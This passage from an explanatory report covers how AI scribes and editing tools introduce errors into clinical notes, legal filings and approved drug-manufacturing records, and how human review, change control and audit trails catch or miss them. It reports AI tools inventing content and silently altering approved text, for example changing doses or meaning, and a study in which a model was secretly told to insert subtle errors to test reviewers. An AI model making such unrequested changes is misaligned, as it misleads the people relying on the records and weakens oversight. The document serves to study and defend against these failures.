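A hallucination can look reasonable. In UTHealth Houston's example, a patient remarks, "We've been exhausted with the kids lately", and the AI scribe records fatigue and increased stress at home as if the patient had reported a symptom. A reviewer who checks only whether the note is plausible would miss this error.

RT Magazine's *AI Scribe Tools Inferior to Human Clinician Notes* describes a more controlled comparison, in which the Veterans Health Administration used audio recordings of standardized visits to compare 11 AI scribes with 18 clinicians. The AI notes were consistently worse. Sorin and Klang add that the test covered five primary care visits and that the human notes were more thorough, better organized and more useful. Differences between patients can't explain the result, because everyone worked from the same visits. But five standardized visits are a narrow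 test, and quality scores don't measure how often errors occur.

Coiera and Fraile-Navarro cite a third kind of evidence, from Y-KNOT, a hospital AI system. Experts rated most of its drafts positively, but judged that about one in six of its pre-anesthesia assessments would negatively affect clinical decisions. Their judgment is closer to what matters for patients than a count of missing facts, but it relies on their opinion of what a doctor would do with the draft.

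Yazdany's slides illustrate what an error count can miss. In a plan she wrote for a lupus patient, she explained why she wanted to reduce the patient's steroids and what to do if side effects returned. A plan written by the scribe listed drugs and doses. Every line could be correct, and the next doctor would still not know the reasoning. Yazdany doesn't use the scribe for the plan because writing it is how she thinks the case through.

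Most of these figures describe drafts. The error rate in signed notes should be lower, because clinicians fix some, but not all, of the errors before signing. Clinicians also make mistakes in notes they write alone, especially when they are tired. Coiera and Fraile-Navarro argue that a fair evaluation would weigh the errors AI scribes introduce against those they prevent.

### What clinicians changed before signing

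A study at the University of California, Irvine, shows how much clinicians edit AI-drafted notes. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (Cho, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared drafts from Abridge, a widely used AI scribe, with the final notes, both preserved in the health-record system's audit trails. The sample covers 34,726 visits by 22,664 patients to 241 clinicians between December 2023 and April 2025. The researchers split the notes into 71,173 pairs of draft and final sections, such as the history of the illness or the plan for treatment.

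To find out whether clinicians translate everyday language into medical terms, the researchers counted both kinds of vocabulary before and after editing. Everyday terms fell by 28.1% and medical terms by 29.1%. Medical terms should have risen if clinicians had mostly been translating, so the researchers conclude that clinicians mainly shorten and reorganize the drafts.

They also used a dictionary of 71,386 term pairs to look for direct translations of everyday terms into medical ones. They counted a translation only if the everyday term disappeared from a section and its medical equivalent appeared there for the first time, as when "high blood pressure" becomes "hypertension". They found 7,576 translations, in 5.8% of the sections, accounting for about 1.2% of all the everyday terms that clinicians deleted.

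Of the 207 clinicians with enough notes to classify, 175 edited moderately, 28 edited very heavily, and four left the vocabulary of every section unchanged. Those four may have checked each draft and found nothing to fix, or they may have signed without reading; comparing the draft with the final note can't show which.

The study by Cho and colleagues also can't show why a clinician deleted something. A deleted sentence may have described an invented symptom or a true but tedious detail. Guo and colleagues list reasons clinicians had to edit AI drafts, including transcription errors, statements attributed to the wrong speaker, missing details and overconfident claims. Cho and colleagues didn't compare the notes with the recordings, so they can't tell how many errors the clinicians removed or left in. Their vocabulary counts would also barely register the most dangerous edits, such as changing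 50 mg to 5 mg, which doesn't replace an everyday word with a medical one.

The study ends with the final note, so it provides no evidence about changes after signing. But it shows that a health system can recover two versions of tens of thousands of notes and compare them with software. The same approach could compare signed notes with the copies and summaries that other clinicians later use, if the system has kept those versions.

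### The consent statements at Sharp HealthCare

Jose Saucedo had a routine physical exam at a Sharp HealthCare clinic in San Diego in July 2025. When he later read his notes online, he found a statement that he had been "advised" that the clinic was recording the visit and had "consented". He says neither happened. His lawyers filed a proposed class action on November 26, 2025.

*Lawsuit claims Sharp HealthCare secretly recorded exam room conversations without patient consent* (De Marco, 2025) summarizes the complaint, which alleges that Sharp began using Abridge in April 2025, recorded patients without permission and sent the audio to Abridge's servers. It also alleges that Abridge automatically inserted false consent statements into patients' charts. The complaint estimates that Sharp may have recorded more than 100,000 patients. When Saucedo complained, the clinic reportedly apologized,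 acknowledged the recording and told him the file might stay on Abridge's servers for about a month.

These are allegations, known mainly from press accounts of the complaint. Sharp declined to comment, and Abridge did not respond to a request for comment, according to Medscape Medical News' *Sharp HealthCare Sued Over AI Scribe, Patient Consent*. The case was still open in April 2026, when eMarketer's *Health systems hit with lawsuits over AI-recorded visits without consent* reported on similar lawsuits against two other California health systems that use Abridge.

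An AI product clearly helped produce the note, but a language model may not have written the disputed sentence. Medscape reports that the complaint calls the sentence boilerplate, which suggests a fixed template. Such a template is easy to explain, since UTHealth Houston advises clinicians to record the patient's consent in the note and supplies a sentence for it. Abridge's website also offers a script for asking permission. If software adds a consent sentence to every note, the sentence will be false whenever a clinician forgets to ask.

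The statement was probably in the draft when the clinician signed it, since Abridge's tool works before the signature. If so, Sharp's problem would be a failed review rather than a change to an approved record. Saucedo has asked the court to order corrections to the records. Until someone makes them, anyone who checks the records will find written evidence that Sharp's patients agreed to the recordings.

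### Diagnoses added at Kaiser Permanente

In January 2026, affiliates of Kaiser Permanente, a large US health insurer and hospital group, agreed to pay $556 million over changes made to records after patients' visits. The case concerned Medicare Advantage, under which the government pays private insurers a fixed amount per patient, with more for sicker patients. A diagnosis counts toward the payment only if the record of an in-person visit supports it. For outpatients, the condition must also have required or affected care at that visit.

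According to the Department of Justice's *Kaiser Permanente Affiliates Pay $556M to Resolve False Claims Act Allegations*, the government alleged that from 2009 to 2018 Kaiser searched patients' past records for diagnoses it had not yet submitted for payment. It allegedly then sent physicians "queries" urging them to add these diagnoses through addenda, often months and sometimes more than a year after the visit. Many of the diagnoses allegedly had nothing to do with the visit. Some patients did not have the condition at all, according to the department's *Government Intervenes in False Claims Act Lawsuits Against Kaiser Permanente Affiliates*.

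The government also alleged that Kaiser set targets for physicians and facilities, tied bonuses to those targets, and ignored warnings from its own physicians and auditors. Bloomberg's *Kaiser Settles Medicare Fraud Allegations for $556 Million* (2026) reports that Kaiser did not admit liability and that no court found it liable.

Nothing in the government's announcements indicates that AI was involved. A whistleblower's complaint, Osinek's *Amended Complaint* (2021), alleges "data mining", but that can mean anything from a simple database search to machine learning. The Department of Justice's *United States' Amended Complaint-in-Intervention* (2022) alleges that Kaiser made addenda easy to write with "SmartPhrases", which are shortcuts that insert prewritten text and don't need AI. Today's AI tools could do the same work faster, since Epic's AI features include coding for this kind of payment.

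The case also shows a limit of the addendum as a safeguard, since an addendum can have the right name and date, leave the original text intact and still contain a false diagnosis. By the government's account, physicians wrote the additions themselves, under pressure. A reader of the full note could see that someone had added the diagnosis a year late. But Medicare calculated its payments from the diagnosis codes that Kaiser submitted, and those codes don't show whether a physician recorded the condition during the visit or in an addendum.

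## Would a second human check catch the change?

Human review protects a record only if reviewers notice the AI's errors, and experiments show that they often don't. It is still the usual remedy. Courts expect lawyers to check what they file, and health systems rely on clinicians to review each AI-drafted note.

### Twenty physicians and four faulty drafts

In 2025, Biro and colleagues published a simulation in which 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites answered patients' online messages. Each physician received 18 messages with AI-drafted replies and could edit the drafts before "sending" them. Four of the drafts had significant errors. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists them: a typo in a medicine's name, outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, a failure to recognize urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and a reply that mistook a child's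 diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, for a stomach bug.

In PcMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 physicians missed, on average, two-thirds of the four faulty AI-generated drafts. At least 13 of them missed each error, and only one caught all four. In a survey afterwards, 90% called the drafts trustworthy and 75% considered them safe to use.

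Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent each faulty draft without edits. That is at most nine people, so at least four others must have edited the draft and left the error in. A logged edit is therefore weak evidence that the reviewer checked the whole document.

Adding another reviewer may also help less than it seems. If two of these physicians, picked at random, had separately reviewed the same faulty draft, both would have missed the error at least 41% of the time (13/20 × 12/19). Reviewers who know that a colleague has already checked a text may read it even less carefully.

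The study was small. All the physicians worked from AI drafts, so it can't show whether they would have caught more errors in a colleague's draft. They also had no correct version to compare against, so they had to find each problem from their own medical knowledge. Reviewing a change to a signed record is easier, provided the reviewer has the signed version and uses it.

### Trust in a tool that is usually right

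Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and disregard evidence against it. Biro and colleagues suspect that the physicians became less watchful because most of the drafts were fine. If so, a more accurate tool could make reviewers worse at catching the errors that remain.

The clearest measurements come from medical imaging. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. To build trust, the first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

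These radiologists were judging images, so the percentages don't apply to documents. The review found no study that directly tested whether fluent, confident AI text has an even stronger effect, but it describes this as plausible.

The amount reviewers edit is only a rough guide to how carefully they read, but data from clinics do show how much they edit. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026), the study behind the 18% omission rate in AI-written notes, reports on 31 physicians who tried an AI scribe at the University of California, Davis. The physicians rated 356 drafts and found that 5.3% had errors that could cause serious harm if left uncorrected. Among 960 notes with editing data, they left 14.9% untouched and changed a median of 9% of the words. One physician changed an average of 1.9% of the words and another changed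 69.3%.

Bala (2026), in *Is AI turning you from physician to proofreader?*, presents the unedited notes as a sign that physicians are becoming less vigilant. Bala works for a medical billing company, and physicians could have left many notes unchanged even after reading them carefully, since they reported no problems in 68% of the drafts they rated. Taylor and colleagues suggest monitoring the trend in unedited notes, because a rise could mean that physicians have started to read less closely.

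### Why a fluent wrong word is hard to see

A correctly spelled wrong word is harder to notice than a typing error such as "modreate", which looks wrong even to someone who hasn't understood the sentence. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* describes an AI summary that called a patient's aortic stenosis (a narrowing of a heart valve) "severe" when it was "moderate". Either word fits the sentence, so a reader needs the source or knowledge of the patient to tell which is right.

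In *Proofreading in Young and Older Adults*, Shafto (2015) gave 48 participants seven minutes to correct each of four passages of about 350 words. Every passage had eight spelling errors, eight grammar errors and eight errors of meaning, such as swapping "smokers" and "nonsmokers". When the errors weren't marked, participants found and corrected 76% of the spelling errors, 63% of the grammar errors and only 39% of the errors of meaning.

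These people knew the passages had errors, and there was one about every 15 words. A lawyer rereading a 20-page brief may have to catch a single changed word without knowing that anything has changed.

Readers also give less scrutiny to words they expect. In *Lexical Stress and Linguistic Predictability Influence Proofreading Behavior*, 90.91% of participants noticed the misspelling "systim" after "cosmos", where "system" is unexpected, compared with 86.67% after "solar". The gap is small, but it matters because language models usually produce words that fit the context, so their mistakes will tend to appear where a reader expects no problem.

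One explanation is "good enough" processing, the theory that people analyze a sentence only as deeply as their task requires. In *Linguistic focus and good-enough representations* (2004), participants read a short text twice and tried to tell whether a word had changed. They were more likely to notice a subtle substitution, such as "cap" for "hat", when the text had drawn attention to the word that changed.

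Frances (2024), in *Good enough processing*, reviewed 21 studies that tested the theory's main claims and found mixed evidence. In *Change detection*, people who read pairs of sentences in a single language noticed changed words at extremely high rates. Readers can evidently spot a changed word when they have just seen the original and are looking for a difference. A second person checking a text after an AI edit rarely works under those conditions unless someone puts the two versions side by side.

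### Three ways to look again

A reviewer can reread the whole text, read a diff of the two versions, or check only the protected content against the signed version. Each method misses different errors:

| Method | What it is good for | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Rereading everything | Faulty reasoning, missing context, errors that were already in the signed version | Plausible changes of meaning |
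| Reading a diff | Any change to the text, however plausible | A serious change among many trivial ones |
| Checking protected content | Doses, names, negations and quotations, even after heavy rewording | Changes to anything not on the list |

*Proofreading familiar text* found that people detected spelling errors faster and more accurately in passages they had read before. That favors sending an edited paper back to its author rather than to a colleague who has never seen it. But the result concerns spelling, and an author who expects "5 mg" could also read past "50 mg".

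A diff shows a checker where the text changed. In Shafto's experiment, bold italics marked the location of every error in half the passages. Overall accuracy was 83% in those passages and 59% in the others. The marks helped most with errors of meaning, raising accuracy by 37 percentage points, compared with 16 for spelling. However, every mark pointed to a real error, whereas a diff also marks harmless edits.

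Suppose an AI tool makes 200 edits to a brief, and one of them changes "may" to "must". At five seconds per edit, a reviewer needs about 17 minutes and is right to accept the edit 199 times. People learn to stop looking from experience like that. If the tool had made only ten edits, the review would take less than a minute, and the serious change would be one of ten.

This argument rests on arithmetic rather than measurement, though it fits the finding that developers prefer to review small repairs. It implies that over-editing can be dangerous even if every extra edit is harmless, because the extra edits use up the reviewer's attention. Software could reduce the problem by listing changes to numbers, names and negations first.

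A diff is of little use when a tool has deliberately reworded almost every sentence, as in a plain-language version of a discharge letter. The reviewer has to check the protected content instead, and should do so in both directions. Looking up each drug and dose from the signed letter in the new version reveals losses and alterations. The reverse check reveals inventions, such as the instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain that an AI scribe added to a note at UC Davis.

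The list has to be specific. A checklist with separate boxes for title, authors, volume and page would have made it harder for the legal team in *Concord* to overlook the errors. Even with a good list, a checker won't catch every change of meaning, such as when Claude Haiku reversed a student's comparison of benefits and drawbacks.

A focused check can be quick. Taylor and colleagues asked physicians whether each draft wrongly included something from the conversation, left something out, invented something, or showed bias. Entering the answers took a median of 38 seconds, not counting the time to read the note. The physicians found wrong doses and a diagnosis of diabetes in a patient who did not have it. But they judged the notes from their own knowledge of the visits, and nobody compared the drafts with recordings, so the number of errors they missed is unknown.

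### Evidence on tracked changes

Tracked changes, which show a diff inside the document, are a common way to review edits, but no published experiment seems to compare them with rereading for catching unwanted AI edits. Researchers have paid more attention to whether people should proofread on paper or on screen. Cambridge Assessment's *What impacts success in proofreading?* found 26 experiments on that question.

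The closest evidence comes from *Beyond the Chat* (2023), which tested an editor called InkSync. The editor marked the insertions and deletions in each edit GPT-4 proposed, and the user accepted or dismissed the edit. In one study, 35 people customized sales emails for a fictional travel agency. The researchers secretly instructed the model to put subtle factual errors in about half of its suggestions.

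| Help available | Wrong edits dismissed or caught |
|---|---|
| Marked edits only | 23.4% |
| Marked edits, with warnings about new information and suggested web searches | 43.5% |
| The same help, followed by a separate audit of the AI's text | 73% |

When edits were marked but participants had no other help, they accepted more than three-quarters of the false ones. Neither the marks nor the original email showed whether an edit was true. The emails were about trips to Madagascar, Jordan and Malaysia, which the researchers chose because participants were unlikely to know them well.

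A signed record does contain the correct text, so a doctor who sees "5 mg" struck through and "50 mg" in its place needs no web search to know that the dose has changed. Tracked changes should therefore work better for signed records than the 23.4% suggests, but nobody has measured how much better. The InkSync study also had no group that received the same false edits without marks, so it can't show how much the marks helped. Its documents were only 100 to 400 words long, so it also doesn't show how people would cope with a long list of edits.

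The audit result is more encouraging. In that stage, a participant was assigned to check highlighted AI text in a finished email and label each passage verified, incorrect or uncertain. Together with the warnings, this stopped or caught about three times as many errors as marked edits alone. Each verification took 44 seconds on average, mostly because people had to search the web. Comparing a dose with the signed letter should be much faster.

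### When a second check is worth its cost

Even a weak check can prevent harm. The physicians in Biro's simulation missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts, but without any review, all of them would have gone out. The law clerk in *Brooks* caught invented quotations that the lawyer would otherwise have filed. The practical question is how much work it takes to catch one serious error:

minutes per error caught = minutes per check / (share of documents with a serious error × share of those errors caught)

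Suppose one letter in 200 has a dangerous change. A one-minute check of doses and drug names that catches 80% of these changes takes 250 minutes, or about four hours, for each one caught. A five-minute reread that catches 40% takes 2,500 minutes, or about 42 hours. These figures are invented, but they show why a narrow check can be worthwhile when a full reread isn't. Four hours of checking is reasonable to prevent a tenfold overdose, but far too much to find a misplaced comma in a newsletter.

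Review can also use up the time the AI was supposed to save. A Dartmouth team analyzed about 146,000 online conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary care physicians and found that AI-drafted replies often missed clinical context. The drafts could add editing work in some cases, according to Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026). If a clinic fills the saved minutes with more appointments, its doctors may have no time left to check the drafts.

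A second check is most likely to be worthwhile when an error could do serious harm, the reviewer has the signed version, and there are only a few items to compare. The check also has to come after the last AI step, which the clerk's review in *Brooks* did not. If a tool makes further edits, the reviewer has to compare at least the changed parts again.

An organization can measure how well its reviewers catch errors by planting a few known ones in test documents, as Biro and colleagues did, and counting how many they correct. If reviewers miss most of the errors, asking the same people to read more carefully is unlikely to be enough.

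## How do drug makers and clinical trials control changes to approved records?

Drug manufacturers have less choice about how to check changes than hospitals or law firms, where the person who signs a document often decides how carefully to check an AI edit. Under good manufacturing practice (GMP), the rules for making medicines to a consistent standard, an approved instruction stays as it is until someone requests a change and the company's quality unit approves it. The industry calls this process change control. The quality unit is a department that can reject procedures and batches.

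### One instruction, from request to review

Suppose the approved instruction for a tablet reads "Mix for 15 minutes". In some batches, the amount of drug varies too much from tablet to tablet, so a production supervisor wants to mix the powder for 25 minutes instead. A typical procedure has six steps:

| Step | What happens to the instruction |
|---|---|
| Request | The supervisor submits the old text, the new text and the reason for the change |
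| Impact assessment | Production, laboratory and regulatory staff work out what else the change affects, since longer mixing can make some tablets dissolve more slowly |
| Approval | The quality unit accepts or rejects the plan |
| Testing | The factory makes trial batches with 25 minutes of mixing and tests the tablets |
| Release | The quality unit signs the new version, and the factory withdraws the old one and trains its operators |
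| Review | After an agreed number of batches, staff check that the change worked and caused no new problems |

Drug makers put more effort into controlling riskier changes. GMP Insiders' *Change Control in Pharmaceutical Industry* describes four classes of change, from minor to critical, so a new mixing time should get far more testing than a corrected typo.

US law requires the core of this procedure. The departments concerned must draft, review and approve production procedures, "including any changes", and the quality unit must approve them too, according to a regulation reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Written procedures; deviations*. The mixing instruction is part of the master production record, the approved recipe for the drug. The factory makes a working copy of this record for each batch, and someone must check that the copy is an "accurate reproduction", date it and sign it, according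 to eCFR's *Batch production and control records*. Under Code of Federal Regulations' *Production record review* (2019), the quality unit must review the completed record before the factory releases the batch.

Suppose an AI formatting tool changes "25 minutes" to "2.5 minutes" after the quality unit has signed. If the error is in one batch's working copy, the accuracy check should catch it by comparing the copy with the master. If the tool altered the master itself, every later copy will match it and pass the check. The error would then be caught only if staff compared the master with the version the quality unit signed, or if an operator suspected that 2.5 minutes was too short.

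Unlike a journal or a court, a drug factory can also catch an unauthorized change by testing its tablets. Powder mixed for only 2.5 minutes would probably make uneven tablets, and the laboratory could reject the batch. But testing gives much less protection if the AI tool alters the test instructions, for example by raising the permitted amount of an impurity from 0.2% to 2%.

### Corrections to clinical-trial data

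Researchers generally need an ethics committee's agreement to change a clinical trial's approved plan, called the protocol, unless participants are in immediate danger. Changes to trial data need a faster procedure because staff routinely correct wrong entries while the trial is running.

The main international guideline is ICH E6(R3), which the International Council for Harmonisation, a body of drug regulators and industry groups, adopted in January 2025. Under this guideline, data systems should preserve the original entry and document every later change. A correction must be justified and supported by source records made around the time of the original entry. The record must also attribute the correction to the person or computer system that made it.

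Suppose a nurse enters a blood pressure of 128, and an AI data-cleaning tool changes it to 182. The guideline calls for a record of both numbers, the tool that made the change and the reason for it. Anyone who then checks the nurse's original reading will see that it doesn't support the change.

The guideline also restricts the sponsor, the company or institution responsible for the trial. A sponsor should not change data that an investigator or participant entered unless the change is justified and documented and the investigator agreed to it in advance. The same restriction applies when a sponsor runs an AI tool over the trial database. The sponsor could ask investigators to agree to a narrow rule, such as converting all weights to kilograms, but a rule like "correct any implausible values" would give the tool far too much freedom.

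European regulators are also writing an annex on computer systems in clinical trials. The European Medicines Agency's (EMA) *Final Minutes* (2026), from a June meeting with national regulators, forecast a mature draft for late 2026.

### Signed electronic records in the US and the EU

Part 11, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulation on electronic records and signatures, requires secure, computer-generated, time-stamped audit trails (eCFR, *Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures*, 1997). Changes must not obscure earlier information, so in the mixing example, a reader must still be able to find "15 minutes" after the instruction changes to 25. Each signature must show the signer's name, the date and time, and its meaning, such as review or approval. The company must also link each signature to its record so that nobody can remove it and attach it to another record by ordinary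 means.

These requirements cover much of what could go wrong with an AI edit, but they leave two points unclear. The audit trail has to record "operator entries and actions", but Part 11 does not define "operator". A company could therefore log an AI edit as an action by the employee who started the tool, who may never have read the new text. Part 11 also requires systems to be able to detect altered records, but it doesn't specify what should happen to a signature when the signed text changes.

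FDA uses discretion in enforcing some of the requirements for system validation and audit trails, according to IntuitionLabs' *21 CFR Part 11* (2025), a guide from a software vendor. That discretion doesn't extend to the underlying manufacturing rules, so a company still has to get changes to its production instructions approved.

The EU counterpart is Annex 11 to its GMP guidelines, last revised in 2011. Under Annex 11, a company should change a computer system only "in a controlled manner in accordance with a defined procedure", as quoted in *Change Control for Computerised Systems*. A much longer draft revision appeared in July 2025, written jointly with the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), a network of medicines inspectorates. Under the 2011 text, companies should consider audit trails based on risk. The draft would require them for systems that control processes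 or manage data, according to ProPharma's *Annex 11 2011 Version vs. Annex 11 2025 Draft Version*.

PIC/S's draft *Annex 11* is clearer than Part 11 about signatures. It requires a system either to prevent changes to a signed record or to make a changed record "clearly appear as unsigned." If the AI tool changed 25 minutes to 2.5, the quality unit's signature would no longer appear valid, and an operator would know not to use the instruction. This is the most useful provision in any of these texts against silent changes to a signed record, but it doesn't protect derived records such as summaries.

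The draft is weaker on logging. It requires the system to log "all manual user interactions", with the old value, the new value and the reason for each change, but an edit that an AI tool makes by itself may not count as a manual interaction. The draft's glossary defines an audit trail more broadly, as a record from which someone can reconstruct how a record was created, modified or deleted, which would include AI edits. Regulators could remove the doubt by deleting "manual" from the final version.

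### Draft Annex 22 and language models

The EU and PIC/S also published a first draft of Annex 22, on AI, in July 2025. It covers AI in "critical" applications, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. PIC/S's *Annex 22* limits these applications to models that are static (they don't keep learning from new data while in use) and deterministic (the same input always produces the same output).

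A language model with frozen parameters meets the first condition but can still fail the second by giving different answers to the same request, as Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes did in Davineni's tests. The draft therefore excludes generative AI and large language models from critical applications. In other applications, qualified staff must always be responsible for checking that the output is suitable.

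A deterministic tool such as find-and-replace can still make errors, but a company can find them in testing and know that the tool will behave the same way on the same file later. Testing a language model doesn't guarantee that it will repeat the same behavior on the same file.

Whether the exclusion covers an AI copy-editor depends on how a company classifies it. It makes more sense to classify the tool by what it can change than by what the company bought it to do. A manager might call it non-critical because it only formats documents, but if it can write to the mixing instruction, it can change the mixing time, which directly affects the product.

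Under the draft, a company that relies on an operator to check a model's output instead of testing the model thoroughly must keep records of the checks and may have to review every output. It should also train the operators and monitor how consistently they perform, as it would for any other manual task. This is more demanding than requiring a person to approve the output. If regulators applied these rules to patient messages, a clinic would have to measure how many faulty draft messages its physicians miss, as Biro and colleagues did.

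Neither EU text appears to be final as of early December 2026. EMA's *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (2026) sets a target of the end of 2026 for sending final versions of both annexes to the European Commission, which publishes them. The June minutes forecast publication of Annex 22 in early 2027, and Pharmaceutical Online's newsletter *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* (2026) still called it a draft on November 17. *Corrigendum*, a notice about the timetable for revising Annex 15, gives April 2028 for publication. Annex 15 covers planned changes as well as the testing of equipment and processes.

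Regulators may drop the exclusion of language models. ISPE, an engineering society for the drug industry, wants them to allow language models in critical applications if a company has rigorously evaluated the models, and argues that the static-models rule will restrict innovation. Industry representatives made a similar request at a February meeting, according to notes from EMA (2026). *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP* (Drapeau, 2026) makes a more technical objection, that the draft's tests don't suit language models. For example, a company must show that its test data wasn't used to train the model, but it usually doesn't know what a commercial model was trained on.

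That argument could also support keeping the ban, since a tool that a company can't test properly is a poor choice for a critical task. EMA hasn't decided. EMA's *Good manufacturing practice* describes a workshop on June 30 and July 1, 2026, where EMA asked experts whether "guardrails" (controls placed around a model) could make generative AI acceptable. EMA asked them how reliably guardrails catch fabricated data, how much human oversight would still be necessary, and whether some decisions should remain off limits regardless of safeguards.

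### The warning letter to Purolea

FDA has applied its existing manufacturing rules to documents written by AI. In April 2026, it sent a warning letter to Purolea Cosmetics Lab, a Michigan company that made homeopathic drugs for conditions such as shingles and genital herpes. DLA Piper's *FDA warning letter highlights risks of using AI in drug manufacturing* (2026) says this was the first time FDA cited a drug manufacturer for relying improperly on AI in its good manufacturing practice (GMP) duties. It was the fourth FDA warning letter to mention AI, according to NutraIngredients' *FDA warning letter surrounding herpes products underscores potential misuse of AI* (2026).

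During an October 2025 inspection, Purolea told investigators that it had used AI agents to create product specifications, procedures and master production records. FDA's *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026) faulted the company for failing to review these documents for accuracy and compliance, which violated the rule that makes the quality unit responsible for approving procedures and specifications. The agency did not object to the use of AI as such. If Purolea resumes production, an authorized person from its quality unit must review and clear any AI output the company uses for GMP work.

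The investigators also found that the company had sold drugs without first validating its manufacturing process, which means showing that it reliably makes an acceptable product. According to FDA's letter, Purolea said it hadn't known about this requirement because its AI agent "never told you it was required". The remedy FDA ordered therefore depends on the reviewer knowing what the documents should contain. An owner who didn't know about process validation could have read every AI-written procedure carefully and still not noticed that one was missing.

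Besides the problems with AI, investigators saw insects and filth in Purolea's facility, and the company had released products without testing them for microbes. Purolea has stopped making drugs. FDA's letter doesn't identify a specific error that AI introduced into a document. The case concerns drafts that nobody properly reviewed, so it isn't an example of a tool altering an approved record.

FDA's reasoning would still apply if an AI tool rewrote an approved procedure. The quality unit would have approved only the old text, so the company would be using unreviewed AI output, as Purolea was. A lawyer quoted in *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing* (Eglovitch, 2026) said the letter doesn't mean the agency opposes AI. BioPharm International's *What FDA's AI Warning Letter Tells Us About GMP Accountability* (2026) likewise concludes that companies can use AI to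 help draft documents if the results go through the usual quality controls.

### Model updates that nobody requested

Change control starts when someone wants to change something. But many companies use AI through an online service, and the supplier can replace the model without the company asking. Suppose a tool has always left the phrase "not more than 2%" alone, but after an update it starts shortening it to "about 2%". Nobody at the factory has changed a procedure or a setting, so nobody has a reason to file a change request.

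Under the EU's draft Annex 11, a company must control any change to a system's software and remains fully responsible even if a supplier runs the system. Its contract should set out how the supplier releases new versions and whether the company can test them first. Periodic reviews should also look for unapproved changes. The draft Annex 22 adds that a company should assess any change to a model and either retest the model or justify not doing so.

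The Annex 22 draft excludes language models, however, so its detailed rules on model changes don't formally apply to the tools most likely to rewrite text. For non-critical uses, a company "may" consider the same principles. The general Annex 11 rules would still apply, but they bind the drug company, not the AI supplier. A small manufacturer may have little power to make a large AI company delay an update or disclose what changed. EMA asked its workshop experts how guardrails could stay effective when a model changes, and how drug companies could keep track of changes made by cloud suppliers.

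If the supplier allows it, a company can choose a fixed version of the model and move to a new one only after testing. It can also run the same test documents through the tool every week and compare the results. But a small test can easily miss a change in how often a rare error occurs. Suppose an update raises the rate of harmful edits fivefold, from one document in 1,000 to one in 200. A weekly test of 100 documents would still find no harmful edits about 61% of the time (0.995^100).

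The company's own staff can also change the tool's behavior by rewording its instructions. Zhu and colleagues reduced over-editing by asking models to preserve the original code, so deleting such a request from the instructions could make the edits larger. The instructions therefore need change control as much as the model does, even though they may look like an ordinary note to an employee.

There seems to be no public case of a supplier's update altering an approved manufacturing record. That is weak reassurance, because a company that didn't know about an update would have no reason to suspect it when a record contained a wrong word.

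### Approving a set of changes in advance

A medical device manufacturer normally needs new FDA authorization before significantly changing a device's software, which is impractical if it wants to improve an AI model several times a year. In 2022, Congress let FDA authorize a predetermined change control plan together with the device, and FDA finalized its guidance on such plans for AI in December 2024.

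A plan describes the changes the manufacturer expects to make, the method for developing and testing them, and their benefits and risks. For example, the manufacturer of a program that finds fractures on X-rays could plan to retrain it with images from new scanners. The plan might require the retrained program to find at least 95% of the fractures in a fixed set of test images. If it does, the manufacturer can release the update without a new submission to FDA. If it doesn't, or if the manufacturer wants the program to look for tumors as well, the plan doesn't cover the change.

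These plans apply only to medical devices, but a drug company could write a similar one for AI edits to its documents. The plan might authorize a tool to apply the house font, renumber headings and replace "mins" with "minutes" without anyone approving each change. A program would then compare the numbers, units, drug names and negations in the old and new versions and block the new version if any differed, for example if 25 minutes had become 2.5.

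The comparison with devices does not hold for testing. A device maker tests one new version of a program before releasing it, but a document tool makes new edits every time someone uses it. Suppose the tool edits 500 representative documents without making a harmful change. At a 95% confidence level, the true rate could still be as high as 0.6%, which would mean about 60 harmful changes in the next 10,000 documents. The company must therefore check each edited document as well as test the tool in advance.

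The plan also has to describe the permitted changes precisely enough for a program to recognize them. "Apply the house font" is precise enough, but "improve clarity" isn't, because a clearer sentence can have a different meaning. So advance approval suits formatting and fixed substitutions, but someone still has to approve the actual text of any free rewording. The plan could also set the tests a new model version has to pass before the company uses it.

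### Compliance and cost

A company can have a change-control system and still not use it. In its warning letter *Cosmetic Solutions LLC* (2024), FDA criticized a manufacturer for not checking whether it had changed other drugs outside its change-control system. Such letters show that violations happen, but not how often, because FDA writes them about problems its inspectors have found.

No published study seems to measure how many unwanted AI changes these rules prevent, or to compare companies that use change control for AI edits with companies that don't. The rules should still make a silent change easier to find, because they require a company to keep the old text, name an approver and test important changes. However, a requirement to log AI edits is useful only if the software logs them.

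There is also little evidence on how much staff time these controls take. Suppose one change request takes three hours, and an AI tool makes 60 small edits to a procedure. Handling each edit as a separate request would take 180 hours. Handling them as a single request would take three hours plus the time to read the edits, but a reviewer could more easily miss a serious one in the long list.

The Annex 11 draft says that reviewing every audit trail entry may not be effective, and tells companies to focus on the riskiest changes. EMA asked its experts whether guardrails for generative AI could become so burdensome that a company should not use it for some critical tasks.

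## Can an audit trail show what an AI tool did?

Record systems often log changes by user account. That worked when only people used the accounts, but an AI tool may run under a doctor's login, and its edits are then recorded under the doctor's name even if the doctor never saw them. The rules don't always prevent this, since Part 11 requires a log of "operator entries" without defining an operator.

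### What an entry has to contain

Suppose Dr. A signs the discharge letter at 2:02 p.m. with a dose of 5 mg. At 2:05, the plain-language tool changes the dose to 50 mg while running under Dr. A's login. The log records this as "2:05 p.m. Document updated by Dr. A."

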